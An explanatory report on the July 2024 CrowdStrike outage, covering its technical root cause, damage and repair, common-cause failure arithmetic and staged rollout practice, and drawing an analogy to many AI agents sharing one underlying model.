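# Simultaneous Fleet-Wide Updates: The July 2024 CrowdStrike Outage and What It Shows About AI Agents

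## How can one update break many machines at the same moment?

A fleet-wide update is a software change that reaches every machine running that software at nearly the same time. Software companies send out these updates every day, and most cause no trouble. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at about 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread because many organisations that use CrowdStrike run critical services. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the outage as a precedent for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks with little human involvement. Many agents depend on the same model, so a change to that model can alter them all at once.

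### Fleets and automatic updates

A fleet is all the machines that run the same software and take updates from the same source, whoever owns them. A hospital's computers and an airline's computers belong to one fleet if both organisations run CrowdStrike's product. An organisation can therefore look after its own machines carefully and still share a weakness with thousands of other organisations.

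CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a small program, called the sensor, on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. (Security engineers also call this kind of program an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents.) The sensor has deep permissions inside the operating system and receives instructions from CrowdStrike's servers. When the company publishes a new file of detection rules, the servers send it to every sensor that is online. Each sensor saves the file to disk, and one of its components reads the file and adjusts what the sensor looks for. Customers don't have to do anything to receive the update. The digital-rights group EFF (2024) points out that this arrangement benefits customers, because what the company learns on one device helps protect the others, but also gives all the devices a single point of failure.

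When each machine updates depends mostly on when it is online. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Computers that did not connect during that window were not affected. The updates were therefore spread over a little more than an hour, which is little time for people to notice the crashes, trace them to a file and withdraw it.

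In 2003, seven security experts warned that most of the world's computers were open to the same viruses at the same time because they ran Microsoft's operating systems. They compared this to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* notes that their paper was commissioned by a trade group whose members objected to Microsoft's market power. The warning concerned attackers, who have to find a weakness and then reach the machines. A bad update needs no attacker, because the vendor's own delivery system takes it to every machine. The vendor doesn't need a monopoly either. CrowdStrike held 18.5 percent of the market for this kind of security software in the second quarter of 2023, according to a market researcher's figures quoted in the New Republic.

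### Code updates and configuration updates

A vendor can change what an installed program does in two ways. A code update replaces all or part of the program with a new version. A configuration update supplies new data or settings that the existing code reads and acts on.

Engineers use settings as well as code because replacing code is slow. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a guide for people who run large computer systems, explains that a code change can require a long and expensive rebuild, whereas a setting lets staff alter a system quickly, for instance in an emergency. But while code usually changes in small steps, with reviews and tests, a single setting can change a system's behaviour drastically, often in an environment that nobody tests or could test. Google's example is a one-line firewall rule that locks administrators out of their own system.

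CrowdStrike released sensor code and detection rules differently. New sensor code went through several types of automated testing, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and only then to customers in general. Customers could also choose to run the newest version of the sensor on some machines and a version one or two releases older on others. Detection rules went out faster because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attack techniques. A rule resembles a completed form. The blank form is part of the sensor's code, and the values an engineer enters are data, which travel in what CrowdStrike calls a channel file. Channel files can also carry other settings, such as whitelisting details, which mark things the sensor should allow (CrowdStrike, 2024). An automatic checker examined each set of rules before publication, but the rules then went out without the gradual release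 that sensor code received, and customers had less control over when and where they arrived. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to stagger the release of rules and give customers more control over them.

A data file can crash a computer just as a bad program can, if the code that reads it runs with deep permissions and meets data it cannot handle. CrowdStrike stressed, accurately, that the file was "not code or a kernel driver" (a kernel driver is a program that runs in the innermost part of the operating system), but the code that reads the file does run with deep permissions. Google also warns that software, data and configuration are hard to separate in practice, since a database, for example, may contain stored procedures that amount to complex applications. A sensible operator would judge a change by how much behaviour it can alter, regardless of whether the file is classed as code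 or data.

### Independent failures and common-cause failures

Computers regularly crash because of problems on the individual machine, such as a worn disk or a conflict between programs. Suppose each machine in a fleet of one million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on a given day, and the crashes are independent, meaning that one crash doesn't change the chance of another. On average, 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 machines crash per day. The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count varies, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so on 19 days out of 20 the count will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060.

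Now suppose the machines never crash independently, but one shared cause crashes all 1,000,000 of them on one day in 1,000. The average is again 1,000 crashes a day, but the standard deviation becomes 1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 31,600.

| One million machines | Independent crashes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | about 31,600 |
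| Ordinary day | 940 to 1,060 crashes | no crashes |
| Worst day in 1,000 | about 1,100 crashes | 1,000,000 crashes |
| Crashes per machine in 1,000 days, on average | 1 | 1 |

As the bottom row shows, a single machine crashes about once every three years in either fleet, so studying one machine would not reveal which fleet it belongs to. The difference appears only across the whole fleet, and it matters because people and equipment for repairs are limited. If technicians can restore 1,200 machines a day, they will almost never fall behind in the fleet with independent crashes. In the fleet with a shared cause, they will have nothing to repair for years, and then a queue that takes 833 days to clear.

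When machines crash independently, a larger fleet has a more predictable crash rate. Ten thousand machines produce 10 crashes a day, give or take 3, which is a swing of about 30 percent. For a million machines the swing is 3 percent, and for a hundred million it is 0.3 percent. Adding machines doesn't reduce the swing if a shared cause hits every machine, and it increases the number that crash together.

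Engineers call the second pattern common-cause failure. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define it, for digital control systems, as two or more components failing at the same time through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In a fleet-wide update, the shared cause is the defect in the file, and the coupling mechanism is the update system that puts the file on every machine within about an hour. A vendor can remove defects before release through better testing, and can weaken the coupling by sending the update to a small group of machines first.

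Real fleets have both kinds of failure. A common way to describe the mixture is the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that comes from shared causes. Suppose it is only 1 percent in the fleet of one million. The average remains 1,000 crashes a day, but on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years, all the machines crash together. That rare event alone raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,200. Yet the fleet has a 96 percent chance of going any given ten years without it. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no shared cause of failure, particularly if its software, and with it the risk, keeps changing.

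### What an AI agent consists of, and which parts agents share

Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result, adjusts the plan and continues until the task is complete or it needs to ask a person something. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It reads each photograph, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts, and a different party usually decides when each one changes.

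| Part | What it does in the expense example | Who usually changes it | Which agents share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the receipts and chooses the next step | The company that provides the model | Agents in any product that runs on that model |
| Harness (instructions and guardrails) | Requires the user's confirmation before a claim goes in | The maker of the product, or the business that sets it up | Agents in that product or that business |
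| Tools | Connect the agent to email, a calendar and the expense system | The operator of each service | Agents that use the service |
| Environment | Determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach | The user or the employer | Usually the agents of one user or organisation |

So one agent can belong to several fleets at once. The expense agent shares its model with agents in products its owner has never heard of, but it may share its instructions only with agents used by the owner's colleagues.

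The model is usually the most widely shared part of an AI agent. It generally runs on the provider's servers, and the agent's own software exchanges text with it over the internet. If the provider replaces the model, every agent that depends on it gets the new behaviour with its next request, without downloading any files to the user's machine. To the user, this looks more like a configuration update than a code update, because the installed software stays the same. The comparison is loose, since the model determines most of what the agent does and replacing it changes far more than an ordinary setting would. Adding a line to the agent's instructions is more like changing a setting.

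*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best count of how many agent products share a model, documented 30 prominent, general-purpose products available at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers, who use their own models. Twenty of the 30 products also supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A shared standard links products less closely than a shared model does, because different makers can implement it with different software. The index is based on public documents rather than tests of the agents. It counts products and does not estimate the larger number of agents running on each model at any time.

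*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for agents, also describes a concentrated market. It puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent and treats a flaw at any one of them as a single point of failure for the applications built on its model. Even without a flaw, the paper adds, a new model can give every agent built on it new abilities and new risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes how faults can spread from one model to the many applications that depend on it, across sectors such as health care and finance.

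Nine of the 30 products in the index let customers choose among providers. Each provider also keeps several model families, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counts as a partial safeguard. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 59 percent of the deployed agents in its survey used more than one model, although 17 of the 20 it studied closely ran on closed commercial models. It found that teams use several models to reduce cost, to handle different kinds of input, and to manage upgrades. Instructions and tests that suit one model can fail with its successor, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. These arrangements rarely provide a backup, however. An agent that needs one model to read images and another to plan its work is exposed to a bad change in either. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced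 AI* (2025) notes a large overlap in their training data.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the arithmetic of common causes to agents. The two economists work in the Federal Reserve System, but they present the paper as preliminary and as their own view. They model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model (a large general model on which others build applications) and treat an accidental bad update as a shock that hits the whole fleet at once. They show that the expected loss on the worst days cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents join the fleet. The argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't establish how often such a shock would occur or how much of a real fleet would go wrong.

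A crashed computer is also easier to recognise than an agent that keeps running but has started to do its job differently. Can we learn from the CrowdStrike outage what happens when many identical agents change at once? Engineers guard against bad updates by releasing each update to a few machines first and watching the result. Would that work for agents too?

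## What happened on 19 July 2024?

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike published a new version of Channel File 291, one of the data files that carry detection rules to its Falcon sensor. One rule in the file made the sensor read an invalid part of the computer's memory. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024, gives the fullest explanation. Because CrowdStrike was explaining its own mistake to customers who might sue, Microsoft's separate examination of the crashes is a useful check.

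### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Programs on a Windows computer often exchange data through channels called named pipes, and attackers' programs use them too. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the July file targeted malicious named pipes that the company had newly observed.

The sensor gained the ability to check named pipes in version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released to customers on 28 February 2024. That version contained a new template, the blank form on which engineers write rules of this kind. A definitions file gave the form 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. A check worked like this:

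1. A program creates a named pipe, and Windows notifies the sensor.
2. The sensor's code gathers 20 pieces of information about the event and puts them in a list in memory.
3. The content interpreter, the component that applies the rules, compares the patterns in a rule's fields with the entries in the list.
4. If the patterns fit, the sensor follows the rule, for example by recording the event or blocking it.

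The 21st field had no corresponding entry. This caused no trouble at first because every rule had a wildcard in that field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter didn't need to look one up. Engineers call this kind of defect a latent fault, which does nothing until some input or event triggers it.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for named pipes, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry of a list that had only 20. It read the value in memory just past the end of the list and treated it as an address. The code checked whether the address was zero, a common sign of a missing value. It was not, so the sensor tried to read from that address, which did not point to valid memory.

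Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms part of this account. Microsoft analysed crash reports from customers' machines and found the same kind of error in CrowdStrike's driver, a read beyond the end of the memory set aside for a list. It did not trace how the file led to the error. However, the crashes that Microsoft and CrowdStrike published occurred at the same instruction, and in both the position to read was 20, which is the 21st entry because programs count positions from zero.

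The July file triggered a mismatch that had been on customers' machines since they installed sensor version 7.11, in some cases for nearly five months. Shorter accounts can mislead readers about this. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes the July file sound like the source of the mismatch.

### Why the computers crashed, and kept crashing

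Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each program has its own memory. If a word processor tries to read an invalid address, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. But code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all shares one memory space and has the highest permissions. An invalid read there may mean that memory is already damaged, so Windows halts the whole machine and shows a blue error screen rather than risk corrupting data.

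CrowdStrike's driver runs in the kernel. The company's engineers had designed the content interpreter to handle faulty rules, but a kernel program cannot recover from some errors. According to the standard Windows message for this crash, the error "cannot be protected by try-except", the usual method of catching an error and continuing.

Security companies accept this danger because a product running in the kernel can, according to Microsoft, see activity across the whole system and is harder for an attacker to switch off. It can also load early in the start-up process, before malicious software can run.

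The driver's early loading is also why restarting often failed to help. After a restart, the driver loaded and read the faulty file still on the disk, a program created a named pipe, and the machine crashed again. CrowdStrike's servers offered a corrected file from 05:27 UTC, but a computer had to stay on long enough to connect and download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart the machine so it could try to download the file, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection starts considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Computers that crashed before downloading it kept crashing and restarting.

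Computers could crash within moments of downloading the file. Some customers found copies of it that contained only zeros and wondered whether these had caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* attributes the zeros to the crash, which happened after the sensor had downloaded and read the file but before Windows finished saving it to disk.

### Why the checks missed the fault

Several checks stood between CrowdStrike's engineers and its customers' computers, and the fault passed all of them.

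When CrowdStrike built the sensor, its tools did not compare the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of values in the code. Engineers tested the new template by hand and with automatic tests on every supported version of Windows. The automatic tests used a fixed set of 12 cases that staff had chosen to represent normal use, and mainly checked whether security data reached the sensor and produced the right alerts. Staff also chose the test data by hand, and every rule they tested had a wildcard in the 21st field.

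On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test with a rule that matched any possible value. Such a rule can show whether a large number of matches slows the computer down, but the test could not expose the fault because the rule behaved like a wildcard.

Microsoft also certifies each new version of the sensor. The tests use the channel files that exist at the time, so they could not cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote in July. Like other sensor code, version 7.11 went through a staged release. Its first users received the defect with the code, but no rule yet used the 21st field. CrowdStrike then released one named-pipe rule to customers on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked.

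On 19 July the last check before release was the content validator, the program that compares new rules with the definitions file. The file listed 21 fields and the new rule was written for 21, so the validator passed it. CrowdStrike did not run the rule through the interpreter on a test machine. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike said it released the rule because of the March test, trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

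One safeguard, a bounds check, could still have worked on the customers' own computers. Before reading an entry from a list, a program can check that the entry's position is within the list's length. This takes very little code, but the interpreter had no such check for this list.

CrowdStrike sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, to explain the outage to a congressional subcommittee in September 2024. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), he wrote that the checks missed a scenario "which had not occurred before". When he answered questions, he called the outage a perfect storm, which suggests that several unrelated things went wrong at once through bad luck. If six independent checks each missed one defect in ten, all six would miss the same defect only once in a million times.

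CrowdStrike's checks were far from independent, and they suffered a common-cause failure. The tests and the early releases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the validator used the same wrong count as the form. Once version 7.11 was in use, a crash was close to inevitable the first time CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific pattern in that field.

### Why every customer received the file at once

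In the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike issued 10 to 12 content updates containing detection rules every day, and that these updates "were distributed to all customers in one session". He said the company had not treated them as code because they were strictly configuration information.

CrowdStrike sent rules out this way to deliver them quickly. Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, mentioned an article in the news outlet Semafor in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that the company put speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied in writing that poor quality control had caused the outage and again pointed to the combination of factors in its root cause analysis, and the hearing did not settle the dispute.

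Customers could do little to protect themselves. Even those who stayed one or two versions behind on sensor code received the July file if their version was 7.11 or later.

The company's long record may have made the practice look safe. At ten to 12 updates a day for ten years, it had sent out about 36,500 to 44,000 releases, and Meyers knew of no earlier case of this problem. That record is good evidence that the process worked for rules like the earlier ones, but it provided no evidence about the 21st field of the named-pipe template, which no earlier rule had used.

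### The damage

The size of the outage is usually given as 8.5 million devices, an estimate Microsoft published on 20 July, the day after the crashes began. Microsoft did not explain how it made the estimate. It could not simply have counted crash reports, because it collects only a sample of them, and only from customers who choose to send them.

The best-known estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, from the insurance company Parametrix. It covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix also estimated that the outage affected 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or 125, which puts the average loss at about $43 million each. Representative Eric Swalwell quoted both estimates at the hearing, giving the $5.4 billion as the cost of the incident. The total cost was probably higher, since the estimate leaves out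 losses to smaller businesses, public bodies, companies abroad and passengers, but it is unclear by how much.

Airlines were among the most visible victims. *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones. Some flights run late on any summer Friday, so the outage may not have caused every delay.

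Hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres could not work normally. Representative Robert Menendez told the hearing that hospitals in New Jersey had delayed or cancelled procedures and that some 911 dispatch centres there had stopped working. These accounts show that the outage affected patients, but not how many were treated late or whether anyone came to lasting harm. Nobody at the hearing gave a figure.

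The outage also affected the US government. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, named the Social Security Administration, the border agency and CISA, which is responsible for the country's civilian cyber defence. He asked why government networks had gone down with commercial ones. Meyers answered that the file went to Windows sensors of the relevant version that were online at the time, whoever owned them.

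In July the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) wrote to CrowdStrike that attackers, presumably targeting its Latin American customers, had already tried to exploit the outage. Over the following days CrowdStrike warned of a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update, both containing software that steals information. Customers were searching online for repair instructions that week, and many would have had reason to trust a file that appeared to come from CrowdStrike.

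### Why the repair was slow

Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those already stuck in a restart loop could not stay on long enough to download the replacement. CrowdStrike had a working way to return the fleet to the previous version, but it required the affected computers to stay on.

Somebody therefore had to go to the machine. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) set out the steps:

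1. Restart the computer in case it can download the corrected file.
2. If it crashes again, start it in Safe Mode or the Windows recovery environment, which load only the basic parts of the system.
3. Open the CrowdStrike folder and delete the faulty channel file.
4. Restart the computer normally.

The steps are short, but someone had to carry them out on each computer. Many organisations encrypt their disks with a Windows feature called BitLocker, and those machines could also require a recovery key, which staff had to find first. Servers rented from cloud companies have no keyboard for a technician to use, but their operators could detach the virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and put the disk back. They could also restore the server from a copy saved before 04:09 UTC, if they had one.

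According to PYMNTS, the outage required millions of hours of manual labour, which is plausible. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers by hand would take about 2.1 million hours, although some machines will have recovered after a restart. Travel could take longer than the repair. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said workers in rural areas could have waited days for the right technician to reach them, and Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

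CrowdStrike later developed faster methods, first a USB drive that started the computer and removed the file automatically, and then a way to fix some machines remotely. On 23 July it added the faulty file to the list of known bad files on its servers, which could be enough for a looping computer with a strong network connection to recover automatically. Meyers told the subcommittee that automated methods arrived "within the next day or so" and accounted for most of the recovery, but in his written statement he dated them to 22 July, three days after the outage. By then many organisations had spent the whole weekend repairing machines by hand.

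CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online on 24 July, and about 99 percent on 29 July, compared with the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the 29 July figure was close to normal. The 24 July figure makes the recovery look more complete than it was because it includes sensors on machines that never crashed. If CrowdStrike had 25 million Windows sensors, a 3 percent shortfall would be 750,000 machines, or about 9 percent of the 8.5 million affected machines that Microsoft counted. An online sensor also shows only that the computer is running. An airline with working computers may still have aircraft and crews in the wrong cities.

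### Would a single test machine have shown the fault?

It probably would, because the file crashed Windows computers with a recent sensor soon after they received it, during normal use of named pipes, and a blue screen is easy to notice.

Not every machine that received the file was certain to crash. The value beyond the end of the list depended on what else was in memory at that moment, and if it had been zero, the code would have skipped the fatal read. But testing the file on a small group of machines would very likely still have exposed the fault. Even if only half of the computers that received the file had crashed within a few minutes, the chance of ten test machines all surviving would have been (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

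The test would have been easy to arrange. The machines had to run Windows with sensor version 7.11 or later, and somebody had to check them before the update went to everyone else. The monitoring also had to count machines that stopped reporting, because a crashed computer can't send an error message. Engineers call the first small group to receive a change the canary, and CrowdStrike could have used its own computers for it. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines that eventually crashed, and then stopped, about 85,000 would have gone down, which would still have been a serious outage.

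CrowdStrike has not really disputed the point. Green said he thought releasing the file in steps would have prevented what happened. When Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether the lack of a phased release had proved catastrophic, he replied by describing the new system. He was more direct with Representative Morgan Luttrell, telling him that CrowdStrike would now detect such a fault internally before it reached customers.

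Delta Air Lines makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, alleging that a test on even one computer would have revealed the crash. The technical evidence supports this claim, but it doesn't settle whether CrowdStrike had a legal duty to run the test. Meyers told Lee that he did not believe it was an industry standard to treat detection rules as code. But Swalwell pointed out that the security firm Symantec had released a faulty update with similar results in 2007. Symantec had responded by releasing updates gradually, adding an automatic way to undo them and moving code out of the kernel.

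A canary could have caught the July file, but not the defect in the code itself. CrowdStrike had released that code in stages in February without any sign of trouble. A small group of test machines shows only what a change does under the conditions on those machines, and in February no machine had a rule that used the 21st field.

Lee and Swalwell also asked whether CrowdStrike could do this work outside the kernel. Had it done so, the sensor would still have failed on 19 July, but Windows could have closed the failed program and kept running. Meyers agreed that a crash in user mode affects only one application, while a crash in the kernel can bring down the whole system. But he defended using the kernel because attackers try to disable security products, and a product with kernel access is better able to stop them. He gave the example of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that regularly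 gains kernel access to try to disable these products. Microsoft accepts that there are good reasons for kernel drivers but asks vendors to weigh them against the loss of resilience, and it has moved some of its own services out of the kernel.

The file was for Windows sensors, so Macs never received it and kept working on 19 July. Swalwell suggested that Apple's tighter limits on kernel access might have prevented a similar incident on its computers. He may be right, but the fact that Macs kept working that day is not evidence for it.

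### What CrowdStrike changed

In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike listed a fix for each weakness it found. The fixes scheduled for August were still to come when it published the analysis.

| Weakness | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | The tools now make the comparison. No other template had the same mismatch | In use from 27 July |
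| The sensor supplied 20 values for a form with 21 fields | The sensor supplies 21 | Update for versions 7.11 and later due by 9 August |
| The interpreter did not check the length of the list | It checks before it reads | Written on 25 July, update due by 9 August |
| Tests had a wildcard in the 21st field | Automatic tests put a specific pattern in each field of every template | Done by 6 August |
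| The validator relied on the wrong count | It accepts only wildcards in the 21st field. Further checks compare each rule with the values the sensor really supplies | Further checks due by 19 August |
| New rules went out without a test of their own | CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release | Done by 6 August |
| All customers received new rules at once | Rules go to a canary group first and then to successive groups of customers, with a wait after each step | Done by 6 August |

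CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and its release process.

Most of these changes address the specific mistake of July 2024. CrowdStrike's statement that the scenario is "now incapable of recurring" refers to this file and this mismatch, and the fixes make that believable. The bounds check also protects the computer if another mismatch in this file gets past the engineers. The staged release matters most for the future, since it can catch a sudden crash whose cause nobody anticipated.

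Customers now have some control over when they receive new rules. Meyers said that the rules go out in successive groups, called rings, starting with CrowdStrike's own machines, then customers who have chosen to be early adopters, then customers in general. A customer can also ask to wait longer or refuse the updates. Meyers recommended putting test systems in the early group, so that an organisation could see any problems before the rules reached its important machines. He also said that CrowdStrike could not override a customer's choice to wait, even for an urgent threat. Customers who delay accept older protection in the meantime.

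When asked whether CrowdStrike would now send fewer updates, Meyers said the company would continue to send them as often as it needed to stay ahead of attackers.

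## How does a staged rollout work, and what can it detect?

In a staged rollout, a vendor releases a change to growing shares of its fleet and checks the results before each step. The first small group is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of dangerous gases. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, most of Google's incidents begin with a release of new code or configuration. Test systems never match the real ones exactly, so some defects get through testing.

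Suppose a company wants to update a program on one million machines from version 1 to version 2. It has to decide which machines to update first, what to compare them with and what to measure. Then it has to wait, and either continue the update or go back to version 1.

### Choosing the canary and the control group

The canary should be small, so that a bad version does little harm, but large and varied enough to behave like the rest of the fleet. Google gives the example of a web service whose new version fails on 20 percent of requests. If the company sends 5 percent of its traffic to that version, only 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent of all requests fail.

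Microsoft uses whole regions of Azure, its cloud service, as canaries. It runs some of its own services there, along with other companies' services and a few invited customers, so that usage resembles that of ordinary regions. It also deliberately causes faults there to practise recovering from them. Updates then move to a pilot phase, which is still fairly small but includes a wider range of hardware.

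Engineers also need a control group, a set of machines that stay on the old version for comparison. Google advises against comparing the canary with its own past because so much else changes over time. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend. Running both versions side by side avoids this problem, since a busy hour or a network failure will affect both groups.

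The two groups should differ only in the version they run. If volunteers went first, their machines might be newer and better maintained than the rest, which could make a fault look milder than it is. Choosing machines at random prevents this. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses data from a video-streaming canary in which each device was equally likely to get the new version or the old one. The company with a million machines might pick 20,000 at random, update half of them and keep the other half as the control.

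### Choosing the measures

Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they reveal problems users would notice, and keeping no more than about a dozen. For a web service, the share of failed requests and the response time are good choices. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming anyone, and if this causes frequent false alarms, staff start to ignore the canary.

The company must also record the measures separately for each version. In the example above, a 1 percent failure rate across the whole service may look like ordinary noise, but a 20 percent rate in the canary is obvious when the control's rate is almost zero. The measurement period also matters, because a measure that counts errors over the past hour will include errors from before the release if the canary lasts only 30 minutes.

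A staged rollout can miss a fault if it compares only averages. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, point out that the average delay can stay the same while the longest delays get longer. The longest delays affect viewers with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays between viewers who have the new software and viewers who don't.

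Counting failed requests is a weak way to monitor an AI agent, because an agent can return a fluent answer that is wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, suggests watching for leaked data and unusual patterns in the agent's tool use. An agent can also behave differently on the same task between runs. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that engineers must tell real deterioration apart from this ordinary variation, which usually takes more runs.

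### Waiting, then promoting or rolling back

The wait after each step is called the bake time. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring it in hours and days rather than minutes, so that people in different time zones and with different habits have time to use the new version. For example, a two-hour bake would miss either office workers, who log on in the morning, or gamers, who log on in the evening.

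Companies disagree about how long to wait at each stage. Microsoft recommends a longer wait for each successive group. An Amazon article quoted by Graphite, a maker of tools for programmers, instead describes waiting at least 12 hours after the first region or group of regions and only two to four hours after each later one. Amazon also requires a minimum amount of use, for example 100 requests of a certain type, because a quiet night can pass without anyone using the part that changed. With long early waits, companies can find faults while few customers are exposed, but they see fewer kinds of use than with long waits later on.

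When the bake time ends, the company either promotes the new version to the next group or rolls it back by returning the canary to the old version. It can also roll forward by releasing a repair on top of the faulty version. That is riskier because the repair is also a new and hurried change.

Sometimes the result is unclear. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for machine-learning models that a company retrains on newer data. The company promotes the new model only if there is some evidence that it is more accurate, and otherwise keeps the old one. This makes sense for a retrained model, whose only purpose is to be more accurate. A security patch is meant to fix a vulnerability, so the company should promote it if nothing has got worse.

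Someone must also have the power to stop the rollout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, recommends deciding before the canary starts what condition should stop it and who may act on that condition. It also recommends freezing the new version during the canary. If the agent kept changing itself, engineers would be watching a different program from the one they had tested.

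After the canary, the update moves through the fleet in rings. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives Azure's order as staging (a test environment), canary, pilot, a lightly used region, a busier region, and then the remaining regions in two halves. Azure's regions come in pairs that hold copies of each other's data, and Azure never updates both regions of a pair in the same half. One Microsoft guide numbers the rings from 0, for quiet and non-critical locations, to 5, for the busiest and most critical.

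This order limits the harm from a bad update, but the first rings also get the lightest use. According to Google, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a quiet ring may not reveal them. Google also recommends tracking crashes and failed requests in the small first stage, then moving to subtler measures once the canary is large enough to give a clear signal.

### How companies automate the decision

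Engineers watching a canary check the results repeatedly so they can stop a bad version quickly. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data, and each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If engineers keep checking a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the overall rate rises above 5 percent.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, testing for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations, while their own sequential test raised none. The sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent however often engineers check.

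Netflix then used the method on real releases. In one canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test flagged it in about 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and the test flagged it after about 65 seconds. The median delay had grown by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The method's inventors chose these two successes, so they do not show how often it misses a fault. Netflix's very large audience also makes detection faster, and the test takes longer for a device that few people own.

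Azure's difficulty is that so much changes at once. Its engineers begin more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45 percent of its clusters (groups of servers) receive several in one day. When servers start failing, it may not be clear which update is responsible. Gandalf, the system that Li and colleagues built, works in three steps:

1. It groups error messages into types and compares the number of each type with a forecast based on the previous 30 days.
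2. It looks for the update behind an unusual rise. An update becomes more suspect if the errors follow it closely and occur mainly on machines that received it, and less suspect if the same errors were there before it arrived.
3. It estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects, and stops the rollout if the damage is large enough.

Gandalf's fast analysis covers the hour before and after each update, when most of Azure's catastrophic faults appear, and a slower one covers 30 days. In 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software around customers' virtual machines, and 92.4 percent of its alarms were correct. It stopped 99.2 percent of the suspect updates before they reached production. That percentage excludes any faults Gandalf missed, although the company reports that no bad rollout of this software caused a major incident.

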